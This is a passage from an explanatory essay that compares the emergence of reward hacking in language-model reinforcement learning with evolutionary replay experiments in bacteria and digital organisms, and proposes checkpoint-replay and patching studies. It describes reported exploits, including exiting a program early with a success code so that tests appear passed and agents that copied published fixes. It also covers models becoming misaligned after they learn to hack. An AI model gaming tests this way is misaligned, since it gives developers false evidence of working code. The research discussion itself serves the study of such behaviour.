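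That potential did not last. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. Some of this variation may be due to chance. If each run had a 25% chance of success at every checkpoint, a set of eight runs would include no successes about 10% of the time and at least four about 11% of the time. But replay success in Avida also fell at times, so a real decline would not be surprising.

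A second experiment separated the effect of the answers a model generates from the effect of how much it learns from them. The team saved answers from the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint, attached random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same two sets of answers, with 16 runs for each combination. The later checkpoint improved more on both sets, gaining 4.5 points against 0.6 with one and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. Blount and colleagues had similarly given the same *citT* plasmid to bacteria from different branches.

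This design would work well for studying exploits. If the chance of hacking rises between two checkpoints, the later model may write the exploit more often, or it may learn more from each success. Training both checkpoints on the same set of answers, some of them hacks, would show which. Mao and colleagues did not study reward hacking, and they switched to a new kind of training instead of resuming the old one, so applying their results to exploits is an inference.

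### Supplying the exploit instead of waiting for it

Researchers can avoid the long wait for a model to find a rare exploit by telling it what the exploit is. Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They taught a pretrained model about several exploits, either by training it on artificial documents that described them or by explaining them in the prompt. One exploit was to end a program early with a signal that normally means success, so that the tests appear to have passed. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which these exploits worked. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

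The design works well for studying what happens after a model has learned to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that misalignment rose when hacking began, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. A study with only three hacking runs out of 40 would have little data for such comparisons.

If a model hacks after reading about an exploit, the run shows that the model can use the exploit and that training will reinforce it, but not how likely the model was to discover it unaided. The researchers also choose which exploits the model knows, so the results do not show which it would have found first. Experiments that gave bacteria an active *citT* gene had the same limitation.

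The documents may do more than convey a fact. In an earlier study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic found that training on documents about reward hacking changes how often models hack. Most of the change came in the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens, and Anthropic names this large volume of text as a key limitation. Researchers could help connect the two approaches with a replay that adds the documents at several checkpoints of an ordinary run and compares the results with restarts that receive unrelated text. If late checkpoints hacked more often than early ones only when given the unrelated text, the earlier training had probably helped the model discover the exploit. If they hacked more often even with the documents, the earlier training had probably also made the exploit easier to learn or more rewarding.

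### Counting again after a patch

Developers usually close an exploit once they find it, and an experiment with bacteria suggests what to check next. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grown in unshaken tubes soon runs short of oxygen below the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. These mutants evolved repeatedly in replicate populations, and the mutations responsible always fell in the same three genetic pathways.

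Lind, Farr and Rainey (2015), in *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways*, deleted all three common pathways and let the bacteria evolve again. Wrinkly spreaders still appeared, through 13 previously unseen pathways, and were about as fit as the usual ones. The new pathways had stayed hidden because the common ones nearly always came first. Lind and colleagues explain this order partly by how a gene is normally kept inactive. If another gene holds it back, any mutation that breaks the restraint will switch it on, and many mutations can do that. Pathways that need a new promoter or a precise change within a protein are rarer.

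Mutation rates matter as well. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* estimates that about 500 different mutations, spread across 16 genes with 2 to 120 in each, can produce a wrinkly spreader. A few sites mutate unusually often, which makes evolution more likely to use certain genes. In *Predicting mutational routes to new adaptive phenotypes* (2019), Lind, Libby and colleagues used models of the three common pathways to predict how often bacteria would use each one. Unexpected sites of frequent mutation made some of the predictions inaccurate.

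By analogy, an exploit that turns up in every hacking run may just be the easiest of several to find, and closing it may expose others that earn as much reward. AI developers have seen signs of this. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair software but looked up the published fix. A search of the training tasks for weaknesses then uncovered many exploits that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing fixes did not cover. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models exploited simulated rules, such as those for drug patents, while the simulation kept adding patches. The models were still finding new loopholes after 100 rounds, because many patches changed a rule's wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

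To run the equivalent of the deletion experiment, a developer would patch the exploit, train again, and count hacking of any kind. In the invented example, the developer could start with 20 restarts from step 750, where 17 of 20 restarts had hacked before the patch. This would take as much training as five full runs. If many of the new restarts soon found another exploit, the earlier training had probably made the model more inclined to look for shortcuts generally. If none did, the change was more likely specific to the old exploit, although zero of 20 is still compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

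Restarts from a run that was heading for one exploit may not be typical of training in general, so new runs from the beginning are also needed. Even if 40 new runs showed no hacking, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Rare routes to hacking may also take longer to appear, so some new runs should continue past the usual stopping point.

### Where a training run differs from a population

A population contains many competing variants, but a training run has a single set of parameters that every update changes. A training run therefore has no rival lineages that could drive an exploit extinct, and no daily transfers that could discard the only copy of a useful change. The closest equivalent to competition is between the answers a model might write, because making one kind more likely makes others less likely.

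This is partly an advantage for replays, because a complete checkpoint contains everything the run carries forward, whereas a clone from a frozen bacterial sample leaves out the rest of its population. Such a checkpoint resembles the whole-population copies that Ferguson and Lalejini used with evolving programs.

Chance also plays a different role in training than in evolution. Luria and Delbrück's experiment supported the view that mutations arise whether or not they are useful. In reinforcement learning, rewards help determine how the parameters change, and chance mostly affects which answers the model generates and which problems it is given. A model can also produce an exploit occasionally from the start, whereas a bacterium either carries a mutation or does not. Potentiation in a training run may therefore often be a gradual rise in the probability of a behavior the model could already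 produce. This is an inference from how the training works, and replays could test it.

A hack can also spread in a way that a mutation cannot, because an update that rewards a hack on one programming problem may make hacks more likely on others. Deng and colleagues built this effect into their simulator and used it to rank problems by how strongly a hack on one would encourage hacks on the rest. The highest-ranked problems produced shortcuts such as programs that returned fixed answers. In one of their two settings, these programs eventually took over, even though they were rare at first and ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests were common. A large rise in hacking between two checkpoints might therefore come from a few problems. Researchers could test this by removing those problems from some of the restarts.

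The largest gap in the replay test is that it cannot show what the model learned before the runs began. All 40 runs in the invented example start from the same pretrained model. If pretraining had already taught it most of what the exploit requires, every run would inherit that advantage, and restarting from checkpoints within those runs could not reveal it. The twelve *E. coli* populations also shared a long earlier history, but a pretrained model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, which may describe the exploit. The 7.5% rate is therefore specific to that pretrained model.

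Measuring the effect of pretraining would mean repeating the count with separately pretrained models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides fifty pretraining runs of small language models, with different sizes and seeds and with saved checkpoints. It found that basic language abilities appear at a similar stage across runs, which suggests that much of what pretraining contributes is repeatable. Rarer abilities may be less repeatable, since Zhao and colleagues found that some depend heavily on the seed. The models with ten seeds per size have at most 410 million parameters, probably too few for the programming exploits studied in larger models, so a first test might need a simpler exploit. Pretraining a model of current commercial size even two or three times for comparison would be extremely expensive, so developers will usually have only one pretraining history to replay from.
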